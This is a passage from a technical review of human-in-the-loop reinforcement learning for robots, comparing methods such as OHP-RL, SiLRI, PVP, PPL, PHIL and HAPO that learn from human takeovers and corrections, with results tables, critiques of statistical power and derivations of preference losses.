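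The gate's range also depends on the size of the reward. SiLRI's reward for success is 10, and with scores that large, OHP-RL's gate could range almost from 0 to 1. The critic's slopes would also be about ten times as steep, while the preference's push on the policy would still be at most 2β. Anyone who reuses the method with a different reward would have to rebalance the two.

### Three tasks on a Franka arm

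Mo and colleagues compared OHP-RL with five other methods on three tasks: pressing a bell, pushing a ball to a target, and picking up and placing a sandbag. The ball's path depends heavily on friction and on where the arm touches it. The sandbag changes shape in the gripper, its starting position varies, and it doesn't always land the same way. The table gives the success rate (%) without human help, then the average time in seconds.

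| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64 / 7.2 | 26 / 10.6 | 12 / 14.3 |
| HACO | 0 / – | 6 / 11.2 | 4 / 16.2 |
| Modified PVP | 100 / 2.4 | 32 / 6.1 | 34 / 9.6 |
| HIL-SERL | 98 / 2.8 | 36 / 5.5 | 16 / 7.4 |
| SiLRI | 100 / 3.7 | 46 / 4.5 | 66 / 7.3 |
| OHP-RL | 100 / 2.4 | 70 / 6.3 | 68 / 7.8 |

Three methods tie in success rate on the bell task. OHP-RL is well ahead on the ball task, and on the sandbag task it matches SiLRI and is far ahead of the rest. It is somewhat slower than the fastest baseline on both of these harder tasks, which Mo and colleagues interpret as a preference for reliability over speed. Its intervention rate fell steadily during training, and by the end it needed less human help than the baselines.

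Mo and colleagues give percentages without the number of trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, but there is an 11% chance that the second is better. With more trials and the same percentages, that chance would shrink.

Every success rate that Mo and colleagues report is an even number, which would fit 50 trials per method, a respectable number for a real robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot-hand research, estimates that it takes about 100 trials to measure a success rate to within 10 points, and 57 matched pairs of trials to detect a 20-point difference between two policies. If there were 50 trials per method, OHP-RL succeeded 35 times on the ball and SiLRI 23 times, a gap that two equally good policies would produce about 2% of the time. On the sandbag,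 the difference between 66% and 68% would be one success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. The same kind of calculation for 66% and 68% gives more than 8,000.

More trials wouldn't be enough, because they measure only how much one trained policy varies. As *Physical AI* points out, measuring how much the training itself varies takes repeated training runs. Here a person is part of every training run, so the runs could differ a lot. Mo and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so the 24-point lead on the ball could partly reflect one good or bad run.

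### Does the gate need the critic?

Mo and colleagues tested three variants of OHP-RL on the bell task. The first fixed β at 0.5. The second kept the gate but trained it towards a constant 0.5 instead of the critic-based target. The third dropped the critic from the policy's loss and left only the preference loss.

| Version | Success (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100 | 2.4 |
| Gate with constant target | 100 | 3.0 |
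| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 76 | 2.4 |
| Preference loss alone | 34 | 7.0 |

Mo and colleagues conclude from the fixed-weight result that β has to vary from state to state. But a gate trained towards 0.5 should end up producing about 0.5, the value the fixed version has from the start. Their plot shows that this gate had high values over a wide area around the bell and barely distinguished risky positions from safe ones, but the version using it still succeeded every time.

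It is hard to see why these two versions differ by 24 points. The gate may have passed through useful values before it settled, or it may have varied in ways that the plot doesn't show. The simpler explanation is that one of the two training runs went badly. HIL-SERL, which has no preference loss, pressed the bell in 98% of trials, more than the fixed version did. If adding the preference loss with a moderate, constant weight really lowers the success rate that much, it isn't clear why the gate with the constant target doesn't cause a similar drop.

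The critic-based target seems to help with speed, since the arm pressed the bell about 0.6 seconds faster. It also concentrated the high values of β close to the bell, where the arm must come straight down and a sideways approach is most likely to fail. This is good evidence that the gate can find a bottleneck. But the gate with the constant target reached the same success rate, so OHP-RL may not need the critic to set the weight, at least on its easiest task.

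The 34% for the preference loss alone is easier to understand. That loss doesn't distinguish 0.6 from 1, and it gives no guidance in states without a takeover. HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections exactly, reached 64% on the same task. The result shows that the preference loss needs another training signal, but that signal doesn't have to come from a critic. PHIL, which also has no critic, combines its preference loss with continued imitation of the original demonstrations. Its policies are also pretrained on those demonstrations, so the preference pairs only have to improve behaviour that already partly works.

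### Corrections that only lead out of danger

SiLRI's drop from 66% to 30% on the sandbag came in a test with rough corrections, where the operator only moved the arm away from the unsafe area. Such corrections suit a preference-based method because they show what to avoid but give little information about what to do next.

OHP-RL's success rate in the same test fell only from 68% to 52%. SiLRI's training also became erratic. Its success rate stayed low for a long time, rose sharply and later dropped again, whereas OHP-RL's improved steadily. OHP-RL's average time rose by about a second, so the rough corrections did affect how it moved.

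Several differences between the losses could explain the result. SiLRI pulls the policy towards a predicted human action with a force that grows with distance, and does so in every state, including ones where nobody took over. If operators always back the arm off in the same way, SiLRI's operator model will also treat them as consistent and tighten the tolerance around the detour. OHP-RL's push is capped and needs a preference pair, and its gate can reduce the weight of a correction that the critic scores poorly. Mo and colleagues credit the preference formulation as a whole. They didn't test a version of SiLRI with a capped pull, or one that applied the pull only at takeovers, so it is unclear how much the comparison with the rejected action contributes.

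The difference in rewards may also have put SiLRI at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues designed it for the larger reward. If Mo and colleagues trained it with their own reward of 1, the critic's slopes would have been about ten times shallower, and the policy would have settled about ten times closer to the operator's action at any given imitation weight. SiLRI adjusts that weight slowly, so at first the policy would have copied the operator much more closely than Zhao and colleagues intended. This would hurt most when the corrections are rough.

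SiLRI's success rate fell by 36 points and OHP-RL's by 16, and this 20-point difference could also be due to chance. If each of the four success rates comes from 50 trials, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to 46 points. OHP-RL quite likely handles rough corrections better, and the training curves also suggest this, but the success rates alone don't establish it.

### Is the critic alone insufficient?

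Mo and colleagues also make a broader claim about the critic-mediated methods. They infer from HACO's scores that discarding the task reward doesn't work in their setting, and from the modified PVP's scores that passing comparisons through the critic alone is "insufficient".

The first inference is reasonable. But if HACO, the method Li and colleagues designed, scores low because it lacks a reward, its scores are weak evidence about whether preferences should train the critic or the policy directly.

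The argument then depends on PVP, which Mo and colleagues modified. Peng and colleagues labelled the person's action +1 at every step of a takeover. The modified version labels it 0.1, and only at the first step, so a 20-step takeover gives the critic one labelled step instead of 20.

A label of +1 would have been too high for most steps in a task with a success reward of 1, but 0.1 can be too low. With a discount factor of 0.98, as in PACT, a step that leads to success 20 steps later is worth about 0.68. If the label and the Bellman target count equally, the critic settles at 0.39 for that action, so a label meant to mark the action as good lowers its score by more than 40%. The label raises the score only if success is more than about 115 steps away or the critic hasn't yet learned that the action leads to success. The correction can still rank above the rejected action if the rejected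 action scores even lower, but the correction's low score weakens the credit that TD learning passes back to earlier steps.

PVP's own ablations on CARLA suggest that it doesn't transfer easily to this setting. Adding a task reward and using a stochastic policy each hurt the original PVP there. The modified PVP uses a task reward and may also share OHP-RL's stochastic policy. The ablations were single runs, but they are a good reason to doubt that the modified PVP represents the best a critic-mediated method can do on this robot.

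The modified PVP did slightly better than HIL-SERL, which uses no labels, on the bell and slightly worse on the ball. On the sandbag, its success rate was 34%, compared with 16% for HIL-SERL. Passing comparisons through the critic may therefore have helped on the task where HIL-SERL did worst.

The policy-side methods still have better results overall. SiLRI and OHP-RL were the top two methods on both harder tasks, and both put human actions into the policy's loss while training the critic on the task reward. This supports using human corrections in the policy's loss in some form. The evidence for comparing them with rejected actions is weaker, because SiLRI makes no such comparison and matched OHP-RL on the sandbag. That evidence comes only from the ball task and the test with rough corrections.

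ReF-HIL, a later critic-mediated system, also counts against the general claim. Its policy loss contains only the critic's scores, so all human guidance passes through the critic. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues reported success rates of 91.7% to 100% on five real tasks, with better results overall than SiLRI, HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger. They used a different robot and different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank ReF-HIL against OHP-RL. ReF-HIL also gets more information from its operators, who mark states from which the arm can't recover, and its critic is designed so that scores rise as actions get closer to the human's. It shows that a carefully shaped critic can be enough to guide the policy. PVP's labels don't ensure that scores rise in this way, and Mo and colleagues' criticism may well be right about PVP.

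OHP-RL would be a good starting point for a clean comparison between training the critic and training the policy directly. Researchers could remove the preference loss from the policy's update and instead train the critic to score each corrective action above the rejected one by some margin, which would avoid having to choose a label such as 0.1. A third version with neither loss would show how much the pairs add. Mo and colleagues ran neither of these variants. Teegavarapu and colleagues come closer by running PVP's critic loss and an imitation loss on the same base algorithm, but the imitation loss uses only the corrective action, so the two losses don't use the same information.

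Such a test would need many training runs, and people tire. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated operator that could do much of the intervening instead. It is likely to intervene when the estimated value of the state has risen by less than a threshold over the last k steps, and its corrections come from a partly trained policy that succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this simulated operator as with real people. The ranking from a simulated operator that reacted to single bad actions matched less closely. However, six algorithms is a small sample, and the researchers had tuned k and the threshold on data from real people.

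The simulated operator evaluates the arm by its progress towards the task reward, so in the bell example it would not correct a sideways lunge that works. To find out whether training the critic or training the policy directly better preserves a preference that the reward leaves out, researchers would have to build that preference into the simulated operator or go back to real operators.

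## PPL: learning from corrections without a critic

OHP-RL puts the preference in the policy's loss but still needs a critic to learn from the task reward. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), which Cai and colleagues published in October 2025, uses no critic or reward, so no value estimate can weaken or distort a correction. Its loss comes from earlier work on preference learning, and the derivation shows which assumptions about the person the loss depends on.

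### From a choice to a loss on the policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a model of how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends on the difference between their scores. Here the score is the optimal advantage A*, which compares an action with acting optimally from the same state:

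P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ( A*(s, a⁺) − A*(s, a⁻) )

σ is the logistic function, so equally good actions each win half the time, and a better action wins more often as the difference grows. Many preference methods use total reward as the score instead. Hejna and colleagues object that with a sparse reward, two clips that both stop short of the goal would tie, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it.

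The next step uses entropy-regularised control, in which the agent earns a bonus of α times its entropy, as in soft actor-critic. The best policy then mixes its actions, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(Q*/α). Dividing by the sum over all actions makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α times the logarithm of that sum is the value of the state, V*. Taking logarithms gives

α log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

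The optimal policy's probabilities therefore already contain its advantages. Substituting them into the first formula, and putting the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, leaves a loss for each preference pair:

−log σ( α [log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s)] )

The loss no longer contains Q, V or the reward. PHIL's loss has the same form, with the imitation loss in place of the negative log-probability. For clips, Hejna and colleagues sum the discounted log-probabilities of all the actions. They prove that their loss recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons that follow the rule.

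### One pair with numbers

In the running example, the agent proposes 0 and the person corrects it to 0.6. Suppose the policy is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 1. The policy is then about half as likely to choose 0.6 as 0, and the difference in log-probability is −0.72. The formula gives a 33% chance that a person would prefer the correction, and the loss is 1.12. If training moves the centre to 0.6, the chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.40.

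But at a centre of 1, the limit of the range, the chance is 84% and the loss is only 0.17. For a bell curve of fixed width, the difference in log-probability keeps growing as the centre moves past the correction, so moving it further always lowers the loss. PACT's policy loss also overshoots, but for a different reason. In PPL, the problem starts with the data. The Bradley–Terry rule estimates how much better an action is from how often it wins. If people had preferred 0.6 to 0 in 67% of comparisons, the centre would have settled at 0.6. In takeover data, the software always labels the person's action as the winner, so the best fit is an infinite gap between the two actions.

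Hejna and colleagues describe a related problem. When data is limited, many policies reach the same lowest loss, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. They give the rejected clip less weight, so the loss favours policies that stay close to the data. *TakeAD* (2025), a driving method, trains by imitation first, then changes the preference loss to prevent needless updates once the expert's action is the policy's most probable choice.

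PPL adds an ordinary imitation loss, −log π(a⁺ | s), at the states where the person took over. Cai and colleagues call the constant β instead of α and set it to 0.1. If the two losses are weighted equally in the example, the centre settles at about 0.63, so the overshoot almost disappears. In that case, the imitation loss initially pushes the policy towards 0.6 about 19 times as hard as the preference loss does.

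### Assumptions that takeovers may break

The optimal advantage assumes that the agent acts optimally after the action in question. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), an unrelated method with the same initials, points out that this differs from the regret of the policy that produced the behaviour. The difference matters for takeovers. If a car is drifting towards the edge of the road, one more step of drift is almost harmless if the driver is optimal and will straighten up at the next step. The person takes over because this agent probably won't. The loss would count the takeover against a single action, even though the person was objecting to everything they expected to follow.

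A person who takes over notices a problem and steers as well as they can, rather than choosing between two given options. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, describes the result as an acceptable recovery that need not be the behaviour the person most wants. That is enough for a preference loss, which only needs the correction to be better than the rejected action. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real interventions don't consistently raise the estimated value of the state, so some corrections may not meet even that condition. Habitual mistakes, such as always braking too hard, don't cancel out over many pairs the way random ones partly do.

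The proof also requires comparisons from all states, but takeovers provide them only for states where a human intervened. Value-based methods such as PVP use TD learning to cover the remaining states. PPL has no critic, so it needs another way to cover them.

### The same comparisons with and without a critic

Before PPL, Hejna and colleagues ran a test close to the controlled one that the studies of takeovers lack. They used the same comparisons of clips to train their own method, which trains the policy directly, and P-IQL, which learns a reward model and then trains a critic and a policy. The six tasks used a simulated robot arm. Each clip was 64 steps long and came from a policy that succeeded about half the time. Training the policy directly worked better on five of the six tasks when the policy saw exact positions and each clip appeared in one comparison. With camera images instead,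 the two methods performed about equally well. The direct method had 2.1 million parameters to P-IQL's 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

An expert network generated the labels in those tests, following the advantage rule that the direct method assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should help P-IQL too, but labels from real people are a better test. On four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each, the direct method beat P-IQL on three and lost on the fourth, 48 to 72. The direct method therefore does at least as well on most of these tasks and is much simpler. However, the comparisons were between clips in a fixed dataset, and P-IQL uses a reward model as well as a critic to train the policy from human labels.

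### Repeating a correction along the predicted path

PPL sends the agent's proposed action to a prediction model every ten steps, which is once a second in the driving task. The model predicts where the car would be at each of the next ten steps if the agent kept repeating that action. The person sees this path as a row of dots and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.

PPL also uses this kind of prediction to produce training data. At each step the person controls, the agent proposes an action, and the model predicts the next L states that would follow from it. PPL stores the preference pair at the current state and at each predicted state. With L = 4, the setting for driving, each human step gives five pairs, so the 2,900 human steps in a typical session give about 14,500.

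Suppose the car is heading straight for a parked van. The agent proposes a steering value of 0, and the person steers at 0.6. PPL records that 0.6 is better than 0 in the current state and in the states the car would reach 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds later if it kept heading for the van. The car never reaches those later states during training because the person has already turned away. But an agent driving without the person would reach them if it turned slightly too late, and HG-DAgger would not have trained it on them.

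This does part of the critic's job, but in the opposite direction. PVP's critic passes value back from the takeover to the steps that led up to it, whereas PPL applies the correction to predicted states, before the trouble in them happens, and leaves the earlier steps unlabelled. The preview partly compensates by letting the person step in sooner. PPL also has no next-state values to average with the label, so it avoids the distortions that Bellman targets can cause. Its errors come from the predicted states and from the assumption that the same correction would still be right in them.

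### How far ahead to predict

If L is too small, the pairs hardly reach beyond the takeover state, so an agent that turns slightly late soon runs out of guidance and the person has to correct it again. If L is too large, the labels become wrong, because steering at 0.6 may no longer be enough just before the van, where a real driver would brake hard.

Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how far the agent's expected return J(π) can fall below the person's, J(π_h). When β is small, the gap is at most of the order of

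√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

ε is the remaining training error. δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits by itself, and δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs differ from what the person and agent would really have done in the predicted states. A longer horizon should reduce δ_dist and increase δ_pref. The formula is useful for understanding L but doesn't guarantee much. In a task with continuous states, a finite list of states never matches the agent's own distribution, so δ_dist as defined is always 1, its maximum, and the bound then permits any gap at all.

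The experimental results fit this reasoning. In MetaDrive, success rose as the horizon L went from 2 to 4 steps and fell at longer horizons. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. Four steps is less than half a second, so the correction stays useful for only a short distance. The best L also depends on the task. Cai and colleagues used L = 6 for a task in which an arm fits a metal ring over a peg.

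Errors in the predicted states matter less. PPL still beat every baseline with random noise of up to 25% of the state's size in driving and in a table-wiping task, and up to 12.5% in the ring task. Predicting states with a simple model of the car's motion, which treats all other traffic as stationary, gave almost the same success rate as running the simulator forward (0.78 against 0.81).

### PPL's results

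Five students with driving licences used a gamepad in the human experiments. The other experiments used a trained neural network instead of a person. The table gives the success rate without help, followed by the number of steps the supervisor controlled. IWR and behavioural cloning are the imitation baselines.

| Task and supervisor | Supervisor alone | PPL | PVP | IWR | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
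| Driving, people | 0.95 | 0.76 / 2,900 | 0.46 / 4,900 | 0.23 / 5,200 | 0.00 / 20,000 |
| Driving, network | 0.83 | 0.80 / 1,200 | 0.56 / 2,500 | 0.33 / 2,700 | 0.12 / 20,000 |
| Table wiping, network | 0.84 | 0.80 / 200 | 0.58 / 2,300 | 0.51 / 2,500 | 0.11 / 10,000 |
| Ring on peg, network | 0.60 | 0.51 / 48,000 | 0.35 / 49,000 | 0.29 / 54,000 | 0.02 / 100,000 |

PPL leads on every task, and each interactive result averages five training runs, more than in most studies of takeovers. A session with a person took 12 minutes. In the first two tasks with a network supervisor, PPL trained for about half as many steps as PVP. The network runs are the fairer comparison because takeovers followed the same look-ahead rule for every method. It is less clear whether the people who trained the baselines also had the preview.

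These results show that PPL learns faster than PVP, but not that it ends up better. PVP's 0.46 was measured after 10,000 steps, and PVP did far better after 40,000.

OHP-RL left open whether the rejected action adds anything. PPL's ablations, run with a network supervising the driving task, suggest that it does. Full PPL reached a success rate of 0.81. Copying the supervisor's action at the predicted states, without comparing it with the rejected one, reached only 0.36, which was worse than the 0.42 from ignoring the predicted states and imitating only at real ones. This is probably because the supervisor's action isn't quite right for the predicted states, so copying it there teaches a mistake, but it is still better than the rejected action. Replacing the rejected action with a random one lowered success to 0.38, so the comparison has to involve an action the agent would really have taken.

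This is the best evidence so far that the rejected action is worth keeping, though the form of the loss matters just as much. Two other preference losses trained on the same pairs reached only 0.35 and 0.32. The preference loss without imitation scored 0.04, as one would expect from a loss that keeps pushing the policy past the correction.

### Real states and mixed corrections

PPL has run only in simulation. Its successor, PHIL, runs on real robots and uses only pairs from states the robot actually reached, so it doesn't require guessing what the person would do in other states. However, this leaves out pairs from the path the robot was about to take.

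Jiang and colleagues also separated the effect of the preference loss from that of the preview. They collected some corrections reactively, with the operator watching the robot, and others proactively, with the headset preview. They then trained on the same recordings with either HG-DAgger's imitation loss or PHIL's preference loss. The table shows success rates (%) averaged over the four tasks, with 25 trials each. The mixed set contains two proactive and three reactive episodes.

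| Corrections | Imitation | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 37 | 31 |
| Proactive | 40 | 54 |
| Mixed | 52 | 12 |

With proactive corrections, the preference loss does better by 14 points, a gain that could only just be due to chance. More surprisingly, mixed corrections improved imitation but severely worsened the preference-trained policy, which failed every attempt at one of the four tasks. Perhaps the two kinds of correction contradict each other. A reactive correction often begins by backing away from a mistake, while a proactive one moves towards the goal, so in similar states the loss may have to rank each above the other. Jiang and colleagues don't test an explanation. Imitation with mixed corrections did about as well as PHIL at its best, so the preference loss's advantage depends heavily on how people correct the robot.

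### HAPO: labelling actions as desirable or undesirable

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply preference learning to vision-language-action models in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. They argue that pairs of better and worse actions from the same state are hard to collect on a robot, because it cannot return to that state and try again. Their method, HAPO, therefore labels actions individually. It labels the last ten actions before a takeover (half a second on their real robot) as undesirable and all others, including the person's corrections, as desirable.

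The loss comes from KTO, a method for language models that learns from separate good and bad examples. For each action it computes

r = log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. A desirable action earns σ(r − z) and an undesirable one σ(z − r), and training maximises the total. The term z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the copy. If z is 0, doubling the probability of an undesirable action lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.33, and halving it raises the score to 0.67. The frozen copy helps the model keep what it already knew.

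The VLA represents movements as tokens, much like words, and a small error in a token counts as much as a large one. HAPO corrects for this by measuring the distance between the model's predicted movement and the recorded one. It gives desirable actions more weight when the model's prediction is far from them, and undesirable actions more weight when it is close. Each batch is half expert demonstrations, a quarter corrections and a quarter undesirable actions.

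Xia and colleagues tested HAPO on four simulated tasks, starting from the public model OpenVLA fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations. They then collected 50 episodes per task with human help. HAPO raised average success from 40.5% to 48%, while imitation on the same data left it at 39%. KTO without the distance weights reached 43.5%. A version with artificial pairs, in which the rejected action was the model's own action plus random noise, fell to 37%. This result is consistent with PPL's trouble with random rejected actions.

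The simulated gain is a modest 7.5 points, which could be chance if each task had 50 trials, or 200 in total, as the even-numbered success rates suggest. HAPO did better on a real robot that fits a square block over a stick. After 20 episodes with human help, it succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 65% for both the original model and imitation. When the researchers moved the stick, it succeeded in 55%, compared with 25% for the original model and 10% for imitation.

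HAPO applies the correction to earlier behaviour, as a critic would, but only within a fixed window before the takeover. If the robot had been going wrong for two seconds, the first second and a half would count as desirable. Wang tries a more flexible approach on 876 corrections from 120 people. One version assumes that the value of the robot's behaviour rises to a peak and then falls until the person steps in, and infers where the peak was. Comparisons built from the behaviour before the takeover were good at predicting when people would intervene, while comparisons between the corrected and planned paths were better for working out what people wanted. Wang uses these comparisons to learn a value function but doesn't train a robot with it.

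*FlowPRO* (2026) gets true pairs by rewinding. When the robot makes a mistake, it moves back to where the error began. The operator uses a stored image to put the objects back in place, then demonstrates the correct movement. Unlike an ordinary takeover, this gives a wrong and a correct movement that were both actually carried out from the same point, but the operator has to rebuild the scene each time.

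### Can the agent outgrow its supervisor?

The main objection to these methods is that an agent with no task reward can't independently tell whether a correction was good, so it may never do better than the person who trained it. PPL ended below its supervisor in all four comparisons, which is consistent with this objection. Cai and colleagues list as a limitation that PPL assumes the expert always knows and demonstrates the best correction. They didn't try PPL with a deliberately weak supervisor.

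The limit on the policy isn't quite the one the objection describes, though, because someone can recognise good driving without being able to produce it. Hejna and colleagues' policies consistently beat policies that copied only the best episodes in the data, so comparisons can take an agent beyond the behaviour it learns from. However, the labels came from an expert network that always succeeded, so the policies surpassed the demonstrations but not the network that judged them. In RLIF, a simulated walker that learned only from the timing of takeovers far outperformed the expert that corrected it. In PPL the same person judges and demonstrates, and the imitation loss keeps the policy near what that person can do.

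The second half of the objection, about poor corrections, is harder to answer. HAPO gives a correction more weight the further it lies from the model's own prediction. That makes sense if the person is right, but it also gives the most weight to a clumsy correction that looks nothing like the model's behaviour. OHP-RL's gate can lower a correction's weight when it conflicts with the critic's estimates. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' trials with four people, HG-DAgger learned something but did worse than Q-OIL, which has a task reward. They attribute this to HG-DAgger's reliance on imperfect corrections. They didn't test a method like PPL, which might tolerate such corrections better than copying does.

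*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists PPL among the methods that only fit the expert's actions and never explore alternatives. Its own driving model practises in a simple reconstruction of each takeover scene and gets a reward for the result. The model scored 89.7 on a standard driving test, 4.9 points above the starting model, although some of that gain comes from extra training on the second before each takeover. But the reward subtracts the car's distance from the expert's path at every step, plus 30 for a collision. A manoeuvre that is safer or quicker than the expert's still loses points for being different, so the expert's path still limits what the model can gain from exploring.

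A better reward would help where it measures what the person wants, which the bell-pressing reward doesn't. With that reward, the arm could learn to press the bell faster than its operator does, but it would still need the operator's corrections to learn to approach the bell from above.
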